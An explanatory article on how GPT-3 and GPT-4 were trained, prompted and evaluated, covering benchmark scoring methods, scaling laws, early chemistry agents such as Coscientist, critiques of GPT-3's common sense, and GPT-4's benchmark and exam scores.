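# From GPT-3 to GPT-4: what the language benchmarks showed, and how far they were from autonomous planning and research

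## How language models are trained, tested and set to work

A large language model is a computer program that predicts how text continues. The American company OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020 and its successor, GPT-4, in March 2023, and test scores rose steeply between the two. In *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020), GPT-3 answered 43.9% of the questions correctly on a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. GPT-4 scored 86.4% on the same test, according to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). Yet GPT-4 failed simple puzzles about restacking blocks, and it could rarely finish a long piece of work without help. Researchers have argued ever since about what the scores measured, and whether a program that writes well can also plan, work alone and do research. Much of that argument depends on how the models are trained and what each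 test counts as success.

### Training

A language model handles text as tokens, each a word or part of a word. Given a stretch of text, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. To produce text, software picks a token using those probabilities, adds it to the end and runs the model again. A ten-page essay takes a few thousand repetitions of this step.

Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its predictions, to reduce the loss. For a single token, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, contains the example "Alice was friends with Bob. Alice went to visit her friend", followed by a blank. If a model early in training gives "Bob" a probability of 0.01, its loss on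 that token is −ln 0.01, or about 4.6. At a probability of 0.5 the loss is 0.69, and at 0.9 it is 0.11. Training averages the loss over many tokens and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the average.

To fill in the blank well, the model has to use a name from the previous sentence, so lowering the loss can require something that looks like comprehension. But the loss depends only on which token the human author wrote, so a false sentence on a web page counts as much as a true one.

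Pre-training is this procedure applied to a very large body of text. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, and OpenAI trained it on 300 billion tokens, most of them from filtered web pages and the rest from books, Wikipedia and pages that people had linked to. The loss falls in a regular way as the amount of training grows. Before GPT-4 was finished, OpenAI fitted the curve L(C) = aC^b + c to much smaller models, where C is the computing power spent on training, b is negative and c is the loss that would remain however much computing power was used. The curve accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss, although the smaller models had used at most a ten-thousandth of its computing power. Abilities were harder to forecast. On one task in OpenAI's GPT-4 report, larger models had been doing worse than smaller ones until GPT-4 reversed the trend.

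Pre-training produces a base model, which continues documents. Given a question, it may answer, or it may add four more questions, as if continuing an exam paper. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) pointed out that predicting the next token on a web page is a different objective from following a user's instructions. Their team at OpenAI addressed this with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They hired 40 contractors to write good answers to sample prompts, and trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers. The contractors then ranked several of the model's answers to the same prompt, and the team trained a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer people would prefer. Finally, the team used reinforcement learning to adjust the language model towards answers that the reward model scored highly.

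The contractors preferred answers from a tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the full GPT-3, which is more than a hundred times bigger. At equal size, they preferred the tuned model's answer 85% of the time. RLHF seems to have done much less for exam performance. OpenAI found that GPT-4's base model and its RLHF version did equally well, on average, on multiple-choice exam questions. The contractors were also judging only the text of the answers, as someone might compare two recipes without cooking either one.

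### Prompting

A user can change what a model does without retraining it, by changing the text it has to continue. Few-shot prompting puts a few solved examples before the question. Brown and colleagues tried it on a test in which the model must supply the last word of a passage. GPT-3 got 76.2% right with no examples and 86.4% with several. Without examples, nothing in the prompt shows that the answer must be exactly one word, so the model also assigns probability to longer continuations that are good English. A single example lowered the score to 72.5%. A benchmark score therefore depends on the prompt as well as the model, which makes comparisons across papers less reliable than they look.

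Chain-of-thought prompting adds worked steps to the examples in a prompt. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) asked a model how many apples a cafeteria has if it starts with 23, uses 20 and buys 6 more. The model replied 27 after an example that gave only the answer. After an example that spelled out its arithmetic, it correctly wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9. Each step the model writes becomes part of the text it uses to predict the next step. The technique raised accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, from 16% to 47%, as quoted in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026).

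Wei's team at Google tested why chain-of-thought prompting worked. Accuracy did not improve when the model wrote a row of dots instead of reasoning steps, or when it wrote the steps after the answer, so the content of the steps and their position both matter. The gains appeared only in models of around 100 billion parameters or more. Smaller models wrote fluent but illogical steps and did worse than they did without them. The team also read through 50 correct answers from a large model and found two that rested on faulty reasoning and were right by coincidence.

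### How a benchmark produces a score

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. The score is usually the share of tasks the model passes, and it depends as much on the rule as on the tasks.

In MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, software gives the model a question and four options, ends the prompt with "Answer:", and reads the probabilities the model assigns to the tokens A, B, C and D. The most probable letter is taken as the model's answer. One sample question in college chemistry asks which of four statements about the lanthanides, a family of metals, is false. The false statement is that their atoms get larger along the series, when in fact they get smaller. GPT-3 scored 26% in college chemistry, about the same as the 25% expected from guessing.

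Multiple-choice tests are inexpensive to run and anyone can repeat them, but the right answer is always among the options, and a model can choose it without being able to apply the knowledge being tested. Hendrycks and colleagues report that GPT-3 could correctly expand PEMDAS, the acronym American schools use for the order of arithmetic operations, but then completed "(1 + 1) × 2 =" with 3.

Code allows a stricter check, because a computer can run it. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, wrote 164 short programming problems by hand, because their training data already contained published solutions to many existing problems. In this benchmark, HumanEval, the model receives a description of a function and writes the function, which must pass a set of automatic tests, on average 7.7 per problem. Comparing the model's code with a reference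 solution would be unreliable, because many different programs do the same job, and wrong programs often resembled the reference more closely than right ones did.

The usual measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts passes. If c of n sampled programs pass, the estimate for a problem is 1 − C(n−c, k)/C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With 50 passes in 200 samples, pass@1 is 25% but pass@10 is about 95%. OpenAI's code model Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one attempt and 70.2% with a hundred, though a user would still need a way to find the attempt that works. The tests can also be too lenient. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023) reports that pass@1 fell by as much as 19.3% when researchers added many more tests to the same problems.

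Many useful requests can't be graded with an answer key or by running code, so evaluators ask people which answer they prefer. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes a website where visitors type any prompt, read replies from two unnamed models and vote before the site reveals the names. A statistical model then gives each language model a strength ξ, such that model m beats model m′ with probability 1/(1 + e^(ξ_m′ − ξ_m)). Equal strengths mean even odds, and a gap of 1 means the stronger model wins about 73% of the time. The site had collected over 3 million votes by the time of *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025).

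Chiang and colleagues found that the crowd's votes agreed well with those of experts. But votes record readers' preferences, and readers' standards change. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) examined votes on models that had not changed between 2023 and 2024. In fourteen frequently repeated pairings, the share of voters who called both answers bad rose from 15.5% to 23.3%, while the stronger model's share of the decisive votes showed no trend in 2024. Preference voting therefore seems decent for ranking models against each other but poor for measuring how good any of them is.

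### Four abilities

People who argue about GPT-4 often conflate four abilities: answering a question, producing a valid plan, carrying out a long task while correcting mistakes, and choosing and pursuing a research question. The Suzuki reaction, in which a palladium catalyst joins two carbon-based molecules, can illustrate the differences.

To make biphenyl, should a chemist combine bromobenzene with phenylboronic acid or with phenylacetylene? The answer, phenylboronic acid, is in the textbooks. Answering takes a single choice, and nothing further depends on it.

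A full procedure for making biphenyl from the bottles on a particular shelf is a plan, a sequence of actions that leads from a given starting state to a goal. Each step has to be possible in the state the earlier steps leave, and one bad step can ruin the rest, even if the procedure looks sensible. Boiko, MacKnight and colleagues (2023), in *Autonomous chemical research with large language models*, asked several models for procedures to make seven compounds. Without web access, every model, including GPT-4, got ibuprofen wrong. For another compound, nitroaniline, the route that general chemical knowledge suggests yields a mixture containing very little of the product. With web search, GPT-4 earned full marks on four of the seven compounds and a bare pass on ibuprofen. The team graded only the written procedures, and it acknowledges that the grading was partly subjective.

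Carrying out a task is a further step, because the system must respond to what happens when it acts. The same team built a system around GPT-4, called Coscientist, and asked it to run a Suzuki reaction and a related one on a laboratory robot. It looked up the reactions, picked suitable reagents, calculated volumes and wrote the robot's program. The program failed because it used a wrong command name for the heating module. Coscientist consulted the robot's manual and corrected the program, which then ran, and chemical analysis found the expected products of both reactions. People moved the plates by hand but made none of the decisions. In a different exercise, on identifying colours, the system needed a hint. The experiment with the two reactions shows that Coscientist could correct an error in a short task when the error was obvious, but a project of several weeks also contains mistakes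 that produce no error message.

Researchers must also decide what to work on. A chemist wondering whether a cheaper metal could replace palladium has to judge whether the question is worth a year, which experiment would settle it, and when to give up. People had chosen Coscientist's goal and supplied its materials. No answer key exists for this ability, and other scientists may need years to judge it. Researchers have begun trying to automate the whole path from idea to manuscript, as *BrainPilot* (2026) notes. In catalysis, though, most work with language models still relied on narrow tasks, hand-picked tools and a lot of human oversight, according to a February 2026 review, *Accelerating Catalyst Materials Discovery With Large Artificial Intelligence Models*. Even the largely automated laboratory imagined in *The convergent laboratory* (2026) keeps human scientists to steer it towards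 meaningful questions.

MMLU tests the first of these abilities almost exclusively. HumanEval requires somewhat more, since a program's steps must work together, but each solution is one short function.

### From model to agent

A language model by itself only produces text. It cannot open a web page or move a pipette. A scaffold is ordinary software that turns this text into actions and returns the results to the model. An agent is a model that runs inside a scaffold and uses those results to choose further actions until it reaches a goal.

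The instructions in Coscientist's scaffold list four commands that GPT-4 may issue: GOOGLE, PYTHON, DOCUMENTATION and EXPERIMENT. When GPT-4 writes one of them, the software carries it out, for example by searching the web or running code in an isolated environment, and returns the result as a new message. GPT-4 then writes the next command. The model's parameters don't change during this process, so the agent has information about the failed robot program only because the scaffold includes it in the model's input.

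A scaffold can strongly affect how well a model performs. Bran, Cox and colleagues (2024), in *Augmenting large language models with chemistry tools*, connected GPT-4 to 18 chemistry tools, and the resulting agent, ChemCrow, planned and carried out the synthesis of an insect repellent and three catalysts. *A review of large language models and autonomous agents in chemistry* reports that human graders gave ChemCrow 9.24 out of 10, against 4.79 for GPT-4 without the tools. It is therefore hard to say what GPT-4 itself could or could not do, because an agent may fail if its scaffold is poorly designed, or succeed largely because of the experts who designed its tools.

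### The models in order

- **2020:** GPT-3, a base model.
- **2022:** GPT-3.5, OpenAI's name for the models between GPT-3 and GPT-4, including the one behind the first ChatGPT.
- **March 2023:** GPT-4, which accepts images as well as text. OpenAI did not disclose its size.
- **2024:** the first reasoning models, beginning with OpenAI's o1, which reinforcement learning had trained to write a long chain of thought before answering.
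- **Late 2026:** OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, Google's Gemini 4 Neon and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, which Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, compare on specialist work such as chip design and biology. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) credits its model with formalizing the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. In the same month Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard it sets for an employee.

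## GPT-3, 2020 to 2022: what it could do and what people concluded

GPT-3 has nearly the same design as GPT-2, which OpenAI had released the year before, but it has 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times GPT-2's 1.5 billion. Brown and colleagues put the computation used to train it at 3,640 petaflop/s-days, or about ten years on a machine performing 10¹⁵ operations a second. The figure follows from the rule of thumb C ≈ 6ND, where C is the number of operations, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens: 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion is about 3.15 × 10²³ operations. The team also trained seven smaller versions, with 125 million to 13 billion parameters, on the same number of tokens, so comparing the models shows fairly directly how size affects performance.

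In 2020 the usual way to make a language model good at a task was fine-tuning, or further training on thousands of examples of that task. OpenAI tested how well GPT-3 could do without it by using few-shot prompting, which puts solved examples in the prompt. The team used between 10 and 100 examples, as many as would fit into the 2,048 tokens (roughly 1,400 words) that the model could process at once.

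### Results on language tasks

With examples in the prompt, GPT-3 correctly answered 71.2% of the quiz questions in TriviaQA without looking anything up. A fine-tuned system that could search 21 million documents had scored 68.0%. On SuperGLUE, a set of eight language-understanding tests, GPT-3 scored 71.8, a little above an older fine-tuned model called BERT-Large and well below the record of 89.0. It scored 49.4%, no better than chance, on the SuperGLUE test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The team tried several phrasings of the question, but none helped.

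GPT-3 translated into English better than out of it. On BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, it scored 39.5 from Romanian into English but 21.0 from English into Romanian. About 93% of its training text was English.

Brown's team left open whether the examples in a prompt teach the model something new or only indicate which of its existing skills to use, and suspected that the answer varies by task. GPT-3 must have learned French during training, since a page of sample sentences can't teach a language. Artificial puzzles are better evidence of learning from the prompt. When the team inserted random punctuation between the letters of a word, GPT-3 recovered the word 8% of the time with no examples and 67% of the time with a hundred. But it could almost never read a word spelled backwards, however many examples it had, probably because it receives text as tokens rather than individual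 letters.

### Arithmetic and news articles

OpenAI used arithmetic to test whether GPT-3 could compute, because nobody had trained it to do sums. The team wrote 2,000 random problems of each type and counted only exactly correct answers.

| Digits in each number | Addition | Subtraction |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 98.9% |
| 3 | 80.2% | 94.2% |
| 4 | about 25% | about 25% |
| 5 | 9–10% | 9–10% |

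The 13-billion-parameter version got two-digit sums right only about half the time and failed at nearly everything harder. To check whether the full model had memorized the answers, the team searched the training data for its three-digit problems and found 17 of the 2,000 additions and 2 of the 2,000 subtractions. Many wrong answers came from failing to carry a 1, which is an error of calculation rather than recall. GPT-3 seems to have learned an unreliable procedure for adding, which broke down as the numbers got longer. It solved single-digit problems with two operations, such as 9 × (7 + 5), only 21.3% of the time.

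The news test result attracted the most attention. The team gave GPT-3 the headlines and subtitles of real stories and had it write articles of about 200 words. Around 80 Americans then read a mixture of these and the human originals and judged which were which. They were right 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Readers were right 86% of the time when the articles came from a small model that the team had deliberately made bad. With GPT-3 articles of about 500 words, readers were again right 52% of the time.

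Only 12% of readers' judgments were correct on the most convincing article, about a split in the United Methodist Church. It stated that a tenth of the church's members had left in 1968 to form the Evangelical United Brethren. In fact, the Brethren merged with the Methodists that year to create the United Methodist Church. Nothing in the prose would have alerted a reader who didn't already know this, and participants were told not to look anything up. The test measured how human the writing seemed, so an article could do well even if its facts were wrong.

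Brown's team reported that GPT-3 repeated itself, lost coherence and contradicted itself over long passages. It also had trouble with everyday physics, such as whether cheese melts in the fridge. Some benchmark text had been in the training data because a bug had stopped OpenAI from removing all of it, and retraining would have cost too much. The team rescored GPT-3 on the questions that showed no overlap, and most scores barely changed.

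### The first MMLU score

GPT-3 scored 43.9% on MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects. This was better than guessing and better than the 34.5% that Hendrycks and colleagues measured for ordinary crowd workers, but far below the roughly 90% they estimated for experts. Its best subject was US foreign policy, at 69%. Oddly, it did better at college mathematics (35.0%) than at elementary mathematics (29.9%), which involves more calculation. Nine of its ten worst subjects were scientific or mathematical subjects that depend on calculation.

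GPT-3's confidence was a poor guide to whether it was right. When asked how many chromosomes a human body cell contains, it chose 23 with 97.5% confidence. The answer is 46, in 23 pairs. Many of its other confident mistakes were also correct answers to slightly different questions. One might expect this from a system that has learned which words occur near each other, though students make the same error.

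Smaller models could also score well. UnifiedQA, an 11-billion-parameter model that other researchers had fine-tuned on question-answering data, got 48.9%, beating a GPT-3 model sixteen times its size.

### Scaling laws and the scaling hypothesis

OpenAI had a reason to expect that a much larger model would be better. A few months before GPT-3 appeared, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, had trained many models of different sizes and found that the loss, the measure of prediction error, falls along smooth curves. When nothing else is a bottleneck, it depends on the number of parameters N as

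L(N) = (N_c / N)^0.076,

where N_c is a constant. Doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by 2^−0.076, or about 0.95. The growth from GPT-2 to GPT-3, by a factor of about 117, should therefore cut the loss by about 30%. Similar laws held for the amount of data and for computing power, with exponents of 0.095 and 0.050. The shape of the network, such as whether it was deep or wide, made very little difference. GPT-3 then extended the curve for computing power by another factor of a hundred, with only a slight departure from it.

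Kaplan's team also gave advice, later shown to be wrong, on how to divide computing power between model size and training text. With ten times the computing power, they recommended a model about 5.4 times as large and only 1.9 times as much text. GPT-3 was accordingly trained on fewer than two tokens per parameter. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) found, from more than 400 training runs, that model and data should grow in equal proportion and that most large models had been trained on far too little text. The corrected rule is about 20 tokens per parameter. According to *Agentic Large Language Models*, the earlier estimate was wrong because it relied on the early part of training runs, which favours large models trained briefly. By the corrected rule, OpenAI could have made better use of GPT-3's computing power by training a model of about 51 billion parameters on a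 trillion tokens.

This correction changed the training recipe but not the main finding that more computing power, sensibly used, reliably lowers the loss. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen went much further in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, an essay on GPT-3. Branwen argued that neural networks acquire new abilities as they absorb more data and computing power, so more of the same training could eventually produce general intelligence. Branwen saw GPT-3 as strong evidence because it was so much larger than its predecessors yet didn't show the diminishing returns that many people expected.

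The argument for this is that the easy early reductions in loss come from learning spelling, grammar and common phrases, after which better prediction increasingly depends on what the text is about. On a shop receipt, a model can lower its loss by learning that a number follows the word "total", but to predict the digits it has to add up the prices. Human writing contains traces of most things people can do, so a model that kept getting better at predicting it would have to learn more and more of them.

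GPT-3's results fit this story up to a point. The versions with 13 billion parameters or fewer scored no better than guessing on MMLU, and only the largest model could reliably add two-digit numbers. But the loss had been falling smoothly while these scores stayed low, so the loss curve is a poor guide to any particular ability. Training gives every token equal weight, and adding up receipts makes up a minute part of the average, so the loss can keep falling for a long time before a model learns to do it. The curve also doesn't show whether the skills that matter for planning or research are common enough in text for a model to learn them at all.

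In the GPT-3 paper, Brown's team warned that scaling up pure prediction was likely to reach limits, and suggested that useful systems "might be better thought of as taking goal-directed actions". They proposed adding human feedback, reinforcement learning and images. OpenAI later added all three, so its subsequent models are hard to treat as a clean test of the scaling hypothesis.

Opinion elsewhere was divided. In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, written two years later, Branwen recalls that many researchers first saw the GPT-3 paper as a waste of computing power for moderate gains. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021), the report of a workshop on GPT-3, says that participants found it remarkable how much had come from size and data alone, and that several expected the trend to continue.

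The forum essay *larger language models may disappoint you* made the opposite forecast. It predicted that larger models would be useful but not "smart" in any way that GPT-3 was not. They would write text that sounded more like abstract reasoning, but this would achieve little. The forecast was badly wrong about AI, since by late 2026 a language model had formalized the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Whether it was wrong about pre-training alone is harder to judge, because the models that did such things had also been trained with a great deal of reinforcement learning.

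### The common-sense tests of Marcus and Davis

The best-known criticism of GPT-3 was *GPT-3, Bloviator* (2020), by the psychologist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis. They wrote short stories that stopped where anyone with common sense could continue them, and let GPT-3 finish. In a test of physical reasoning, a host wants to serve dinner in the living room, but the table is wider than the doorway. In GPT-3's continuation, the host removes the door by cutting it in half with a table saw and taking away the top half. This would not widen the doorway, and a table saw is a fixed bench tool that can't be used on a hanging door. In a test of social reasoning, a lawyer finds a stain on their suit trousers on the morning of a court appearance and owns a clean, stylish bathing suit. In GPT-3's continuation, the lawyer wears the bathing suit to court.

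Each sentence in these continuations is grammatical and follows smoothly from the one before, but the actions do not fit their purposes. Marcus and Davis concluded that GPT-3 had no idea what it was talking about. Other critics went further and argued that text alone cannot teach a model what words mean.

Marcus and Davis's collection does not show how often GPT-3 failed. They published all their prompts, described the experiments as haphazard and discouraged anyone from using them as a benchmark. They had also tried candidate prompts on AI Dungeon, a game that ran on a version of GPT-3, and discarded the ones it handled well without keeping a record. This is a reasonable way to look for weaknesses, but it makes the proportion of failures in the collection meaningless.

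Defenders of GPT-3 also blamed the prompts. A base model continues documents, and a story in which a lawyer notices a stylish bathing suit may well be a comedy. If so, the absurd ending is a good prediction and reveals little about whether the model could give sensible advice. GPT-3's skill could vary greatly with the wording of a request. For example, it could sort lists of whole numbers well in one format and badly in another. A single failure is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks an ability.

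This reply is right about single failures, but if a person has to try several prompts and recognize the good answer, some of the common sense is coming from the person. A system working alone has to produce the sensible continuation without someone choosing it. The prompting defence therefore supports the claim that GPT-3 had absorbed a lot about the world much better than it supports any claim that GPT-3 could use that knowledge reliably.

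The critics' examples also went out of date. Marcus had earlier published a set of questions that GPT-2 got wrong. *Is GPT-3 capable of reasoning*, a post on the forum LessWrong, put the same questions to GPT-3, which handled all of them well. The post took this as proof of some understanding. A more cautious reading is that failures on particular questions are a poor guide to what the next model will be unable to do.

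### What changed before GPT-4

Between 2020 and 2022, researchers found ways to improve on GPT-3 besides making the model larger. Each comparison below changes one main thing, which helps separate the effect of scale from the effects of later training and prompting.

| Change | Compared with | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger model | GPT-3 with 13 billion parameters, same number of tokens | MMLU: 26.0% to 43.9% | Hendrycks and colleagues |
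| Smaller model, more text | Gopher (280 billion parameters), same computing power | MMLU: up by more than 7 points, to 67.5% | *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* |
| Further training on code | GPT model of the same size | HumanEval: 0% to 28.8% | Chen and colleagues |
| Training on human demonstrations and preferences | GPT-3, same size | Contractors preferred the new answers 85% of the time | Ouyang and colleagues |
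| Chain-of-thought prompt | Same model, ordinary examples | GSM8K: 16% to 47% | *Agentic Large Language Models* |

The first two rows show gains from pre-training. The second row is for Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. It outperformed GPT-3 on a wide range of tasks at well under half its size.

The gain in programming came from the training data. Chen and colleagues made Codex by training GPT models on 159 gigabytes of Python code from public repositories. They report that GPT-3 scored 0% on HumanEval, the programming test, but the model in their chart has 12 billion parameters, far fewer than the full GPT-3. The Codex model that scored 28.8% is the same size, which makes the comparison fairer. Even a Codex model with 300 million parameters solved 13.2% of the problems. Starting from a model already trained on ordinary text made training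 faster but didn't improve the final result, so Codex's skill evidently owed little to that text.

Codex could also fail at a sequence of steps even when it could do each one, a weakness that matters more for planning than its average score does. Chen's team built problems from 13 simple operations on a piece of text, such as converting it to lower case or deleting every third character, and asked Codex for functions that performed several in a row. Each added operation cut the success rate by a factor of two to three. At a factor of 2.5, a chain of five operations succeeds about one thirty-ninth as often as a single one. The team remarked that a programmer who can chain two such operations should be able to chain any number. Researchers who tested GPT-3 on planning puzzles found a similar weakness, as it almost never solved them.

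Ouyang and colleagues made InstructGPT by training GPT-3 further on human data, including feedback, without changing its architecture. InstructGPT followed explicit constraints in a request more reliably. Contractors preferred even a far smaller tuned model to the full GPT-3, but this is weak evidence that the smaller model had more knowledge. It was better at treating a prompt as a request for an answer, which removed much of the difficulty that GPT-3's defenders had blamed on prompting.

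People outside OpenAI could find such changes confusing. *Is Open AI cooking the books on GPT-3* (2022), a post on a statistics blog, describes asking GPT-3 to explain meaningless correlations between Donald Trump's tweets and distant events. At first GPT-3 invented theories, including one about the North Korean economy, but in a later test it replied every time that there was no known reason. The writer suspected OpenAI of correcting individual answers. Instruction training is a likelier explanation, since OpenAI had by then made its InstructGPT models the default, but nobody outside the company could check.

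Chain-of-thought prompting required no training. Wei and colleagues put eight worked examples in the prompt for Google's PaLM, a model with 540 billion parameters, and got the best result then known on GSM8K, the set of school word problems. PaLM beat a version of GPT-3 that researchers had fine-tuned and paired with a second model to check its answers. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) notes that the instruction "Let's think step by step" soon proved often sufficient without any examples. The technique still helped only large models, but its success suggests that some of GPT-3's failures in 2020 came from having to answer immediately, without writing down intermediate steps such as carried digits.

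OpenAI combined these methods in its GPT-3.5 models of 2022, which it trained on a mixture of text and code and then tuned to follow instructions. Their advantage over GPT-3 therefore has no single cause, and their higher scores alone are not evidence for the scaling hypothesis.

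## GPT-4 in March 2023: the benchmark and exam results

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, about seven months after it finished training. The score tables in OpenAI's report compare GPT-4 with GPT-3.5 and other companies' models, but not with GPT-3. GPT-3's scores have to come from older papers, which used different testing methods. To allow a direct comparison, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *GPT-Fathom*, ran the same tests on GPT-3, several versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 before OpenAI withdrew the older models.

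### Six benchmarks

All scores are percentages. The last column gives the results for GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, in that order, when one team tested all three in the same way.

| Benchmark | Task | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Same method for all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Answer multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects | 43.9 | 70.0 | 86.4 | 34.3, 66.6, 83.7 |
| HellaSwag | Choose the ending of a story or set of instructions | 79.3 | 85.5 | 95.3 | 22.8, 78.9, 92.4 |
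| WinoGrande | Work out what an ambiguous word refers to | 77.7 | 81.6 | 87.5 | 48.0, 65.8, 86.7 |
| ARC, harder set | Answer school science questions | 51.5 | 85.2 | 96.3 | 35.9, 82.9, 94.9 |
| HumanEval | Write a short Python function that passes tests | 0 | 48.1 | 67.0 | 0.0, 53.9, 66.3 |
| GSM8K | Solve school word problems in two to eight steps | – | 57.1 | 92.0 | 12.1, 78.2, 92.1 |

GPT-3's scores come from Hendrycks and colleagues for MMLU, Brown and colleagues for the next three tests, and Chen and colleagues for HumanEval. The HumanEval score is for a model with 12 billion parameters instead of 175 billion. The GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 columns are OpenAI's own figures. The last column is from Zheng and colleagues, who used the March 2023 versions of both newer models.

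On MMLU, the share of wrong answers fell from 56% to 30% and then to under 14%, roughly halving each time. Hendrycks and colleagues had expected their test to remain an "enduring and informative goalpost", but two and a half years later GPT-4 was within 3.4 points of their estimate for human experts. OpenAI also machine-translated the questions into 26 languages. In 24 of them, including Latvian, Welsh and Swahili, GPT-4 beat every earlier model's score in English. GPT-3 had been much weaker outside English.

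GPT-3's score on HellaSwag depends heavily on the method of testing. Brown and colleagues calculated the probability GPT-3 gave each possible ending and counted the most probable one as its choice. OpenAI gave GPT-4 all the endings, labelled with letters, and had it pick a letter. When Zheng and colleagues made GPT-3 write the letter, its score dropped from 79.3% to 22.8%, slightly worse than guessing. The gain from GPT-3 to GPT-4 is therefore 16 points or 70, depending on which GPT-3 score is used. GPT-3 had evidently learned a good deal about how everyday scenes continue, but it could not use this to answer a question in exam form. Zheng's team counts that as a real failing, because following instructions is part of what users need. That seems right for judging a product, but the 70-point gain exaggerates how much more GPT-4 had learned about everyday life. People score 95.6% on HellaSwag,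 so GPT-4's score also left almost no room to measure later progress.

GPT-4's score of 92% on GSM8K overturned a forecast made seventeen months earlier. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) introduced the test at OpenAI in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, with problems that a bright middle-school student should be able to solve. They trained GPT-3 models of several sizes on 7,500 examples, extended the trend, and estimated that reaching 80% would take a model with 10¹⁶ parameters, about 57,000 times as many as GPT-3. Nobody in 2023 could have trained a model of that size. The extrapolation was explicitly naive and held everything in the training recipe fixed except the number of parameters.

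However, some of the 92% needs discounting. OpenAI had mixed part of GSM8K's training set, though not its test questions, into GPT-4's pre-training data. OpenAI describes the result as between a true few-shot score and one from a model tuned for the benchmark. It also let GPT-4 write out a chain of thought but lists no such help for GPT-3.5. On the same test, Cobbe and colleagues found that a 6-billion-parameter model scored 20.6% when it wrote out its steps and 5.2% when it gave only the answer. When both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used chains of thought, Zheng and colleagues measured a 14-point gap between them, compared with 35 points in OpenAI's table.

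The answer key also contains errors. In one of the three sample problems that Cobbe's team printed, Tina buys 36 sodas for a party of six. Three people drink 3 each, two drink 4 each and one drinks 5, which leaves 14. The printed solution mistakenly adds another 3 to the number drunk and gives the answer as 11. The team estimated that fewer than 2% of its problems contained serious errors.

On HumanEval, GPT-4 solved 67.0% of the problems on the first attempt, compared with 48.1% for GPT-3.5. But other researchers had already reached 65.8% with GPT-3.5 by using CodeT, a method in which the model also writes tests and software uses them to choose among its programs. CodeT improved the score almost as much as moving to GPT-4 did.

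GPT-4 also changed during 2023. Zheng's team found that between the March and June versions, its score on predicting a passage's last word rose from 78.6% to 87.8%, while its score on GSM8K problems in ten languages other than English fell from 82.2% to 68.7%.

### The exams

OpenAI also gave GPT-4 exams written for people, without training it for those exams. For multiple-choice questions, the prompt included similar questions with worked explanations, and GPT-4 wrote its own explanation before choosing an answer. Hired graders with relevant experience marked the essays. The AP exams below are American tests of college-level work for high school students, scored from 1 to 5.

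| Exam | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | GPT-4's percentile among people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform Bar Exam | 213 / 400 | 298 / 400 | about 90th |
| Biology Olympiad semifinal | 43 / 150 | 87 / 150 | 99th–100th |
| AP Chemistry | 2 | 4 | 71st–88th |
| AP Calculus BC | 1 | 4 | 43rd–59th |
| AMC 12 (school mathematics contest) | 30 / 150 | 60 / 150 | 45th–66th |
| AMC 10 (the same, for younger students) | 36 / 150 | 30 / 150 | 6th–12th |
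| GRE Writing | 4 / 6 | 4 / 6 | about 54th |
| AP English Language | 2 | 2 | 14th–44th |
| AP English Literature | 2 | 2 | 8th–22nd |
| Leetcode programming problems, hard | 0 / 45 | 3 / 45 | – |
| Codeforces programming contests (rating) | 260 | 392 | below 5th |

The bar exam, which American law graduates sit before they can practise, attracted the most attention. Multiple-choice questions make up half the score, and essays and a practical exercise make up the rest. A sample question concerns a collision at a rail crossing. Can a local resident who did not see it testify that trains always whistle there? (Yes, as evidence of a routine practice.)

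*GPT Takes the Bar Exam* (Bommarito and Katz, December 2022) tested a GPT-3.5 model on a practice version of the bar exam's multiple-choice half. The model got 50.3% right, against an average of 68% for students and 25% for guessing. The right answer was among its top two choices 71% of the time, which suggested it was often close. Training it further on 200 practice questions made it worse.

Bommarito and Katz forecast that a model might well pass the bar exam within 0 to 18 months, and GPT-4 passed in under three. The forecast was less daring than it looks, because they had heard anecdotes about GPT-4, which OpenAI had finished training in August 2022. They note that a scaled score of 133 on the multiple-choice half is enough in New York, which corresponds to 266 out of 400 on the whole exam. GPT-3.5 scored well below that threshold and GPT-4 comfortably above it. That comparison doesn't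 depend on GPT-4's reported percentile, which other researchers later disputed.

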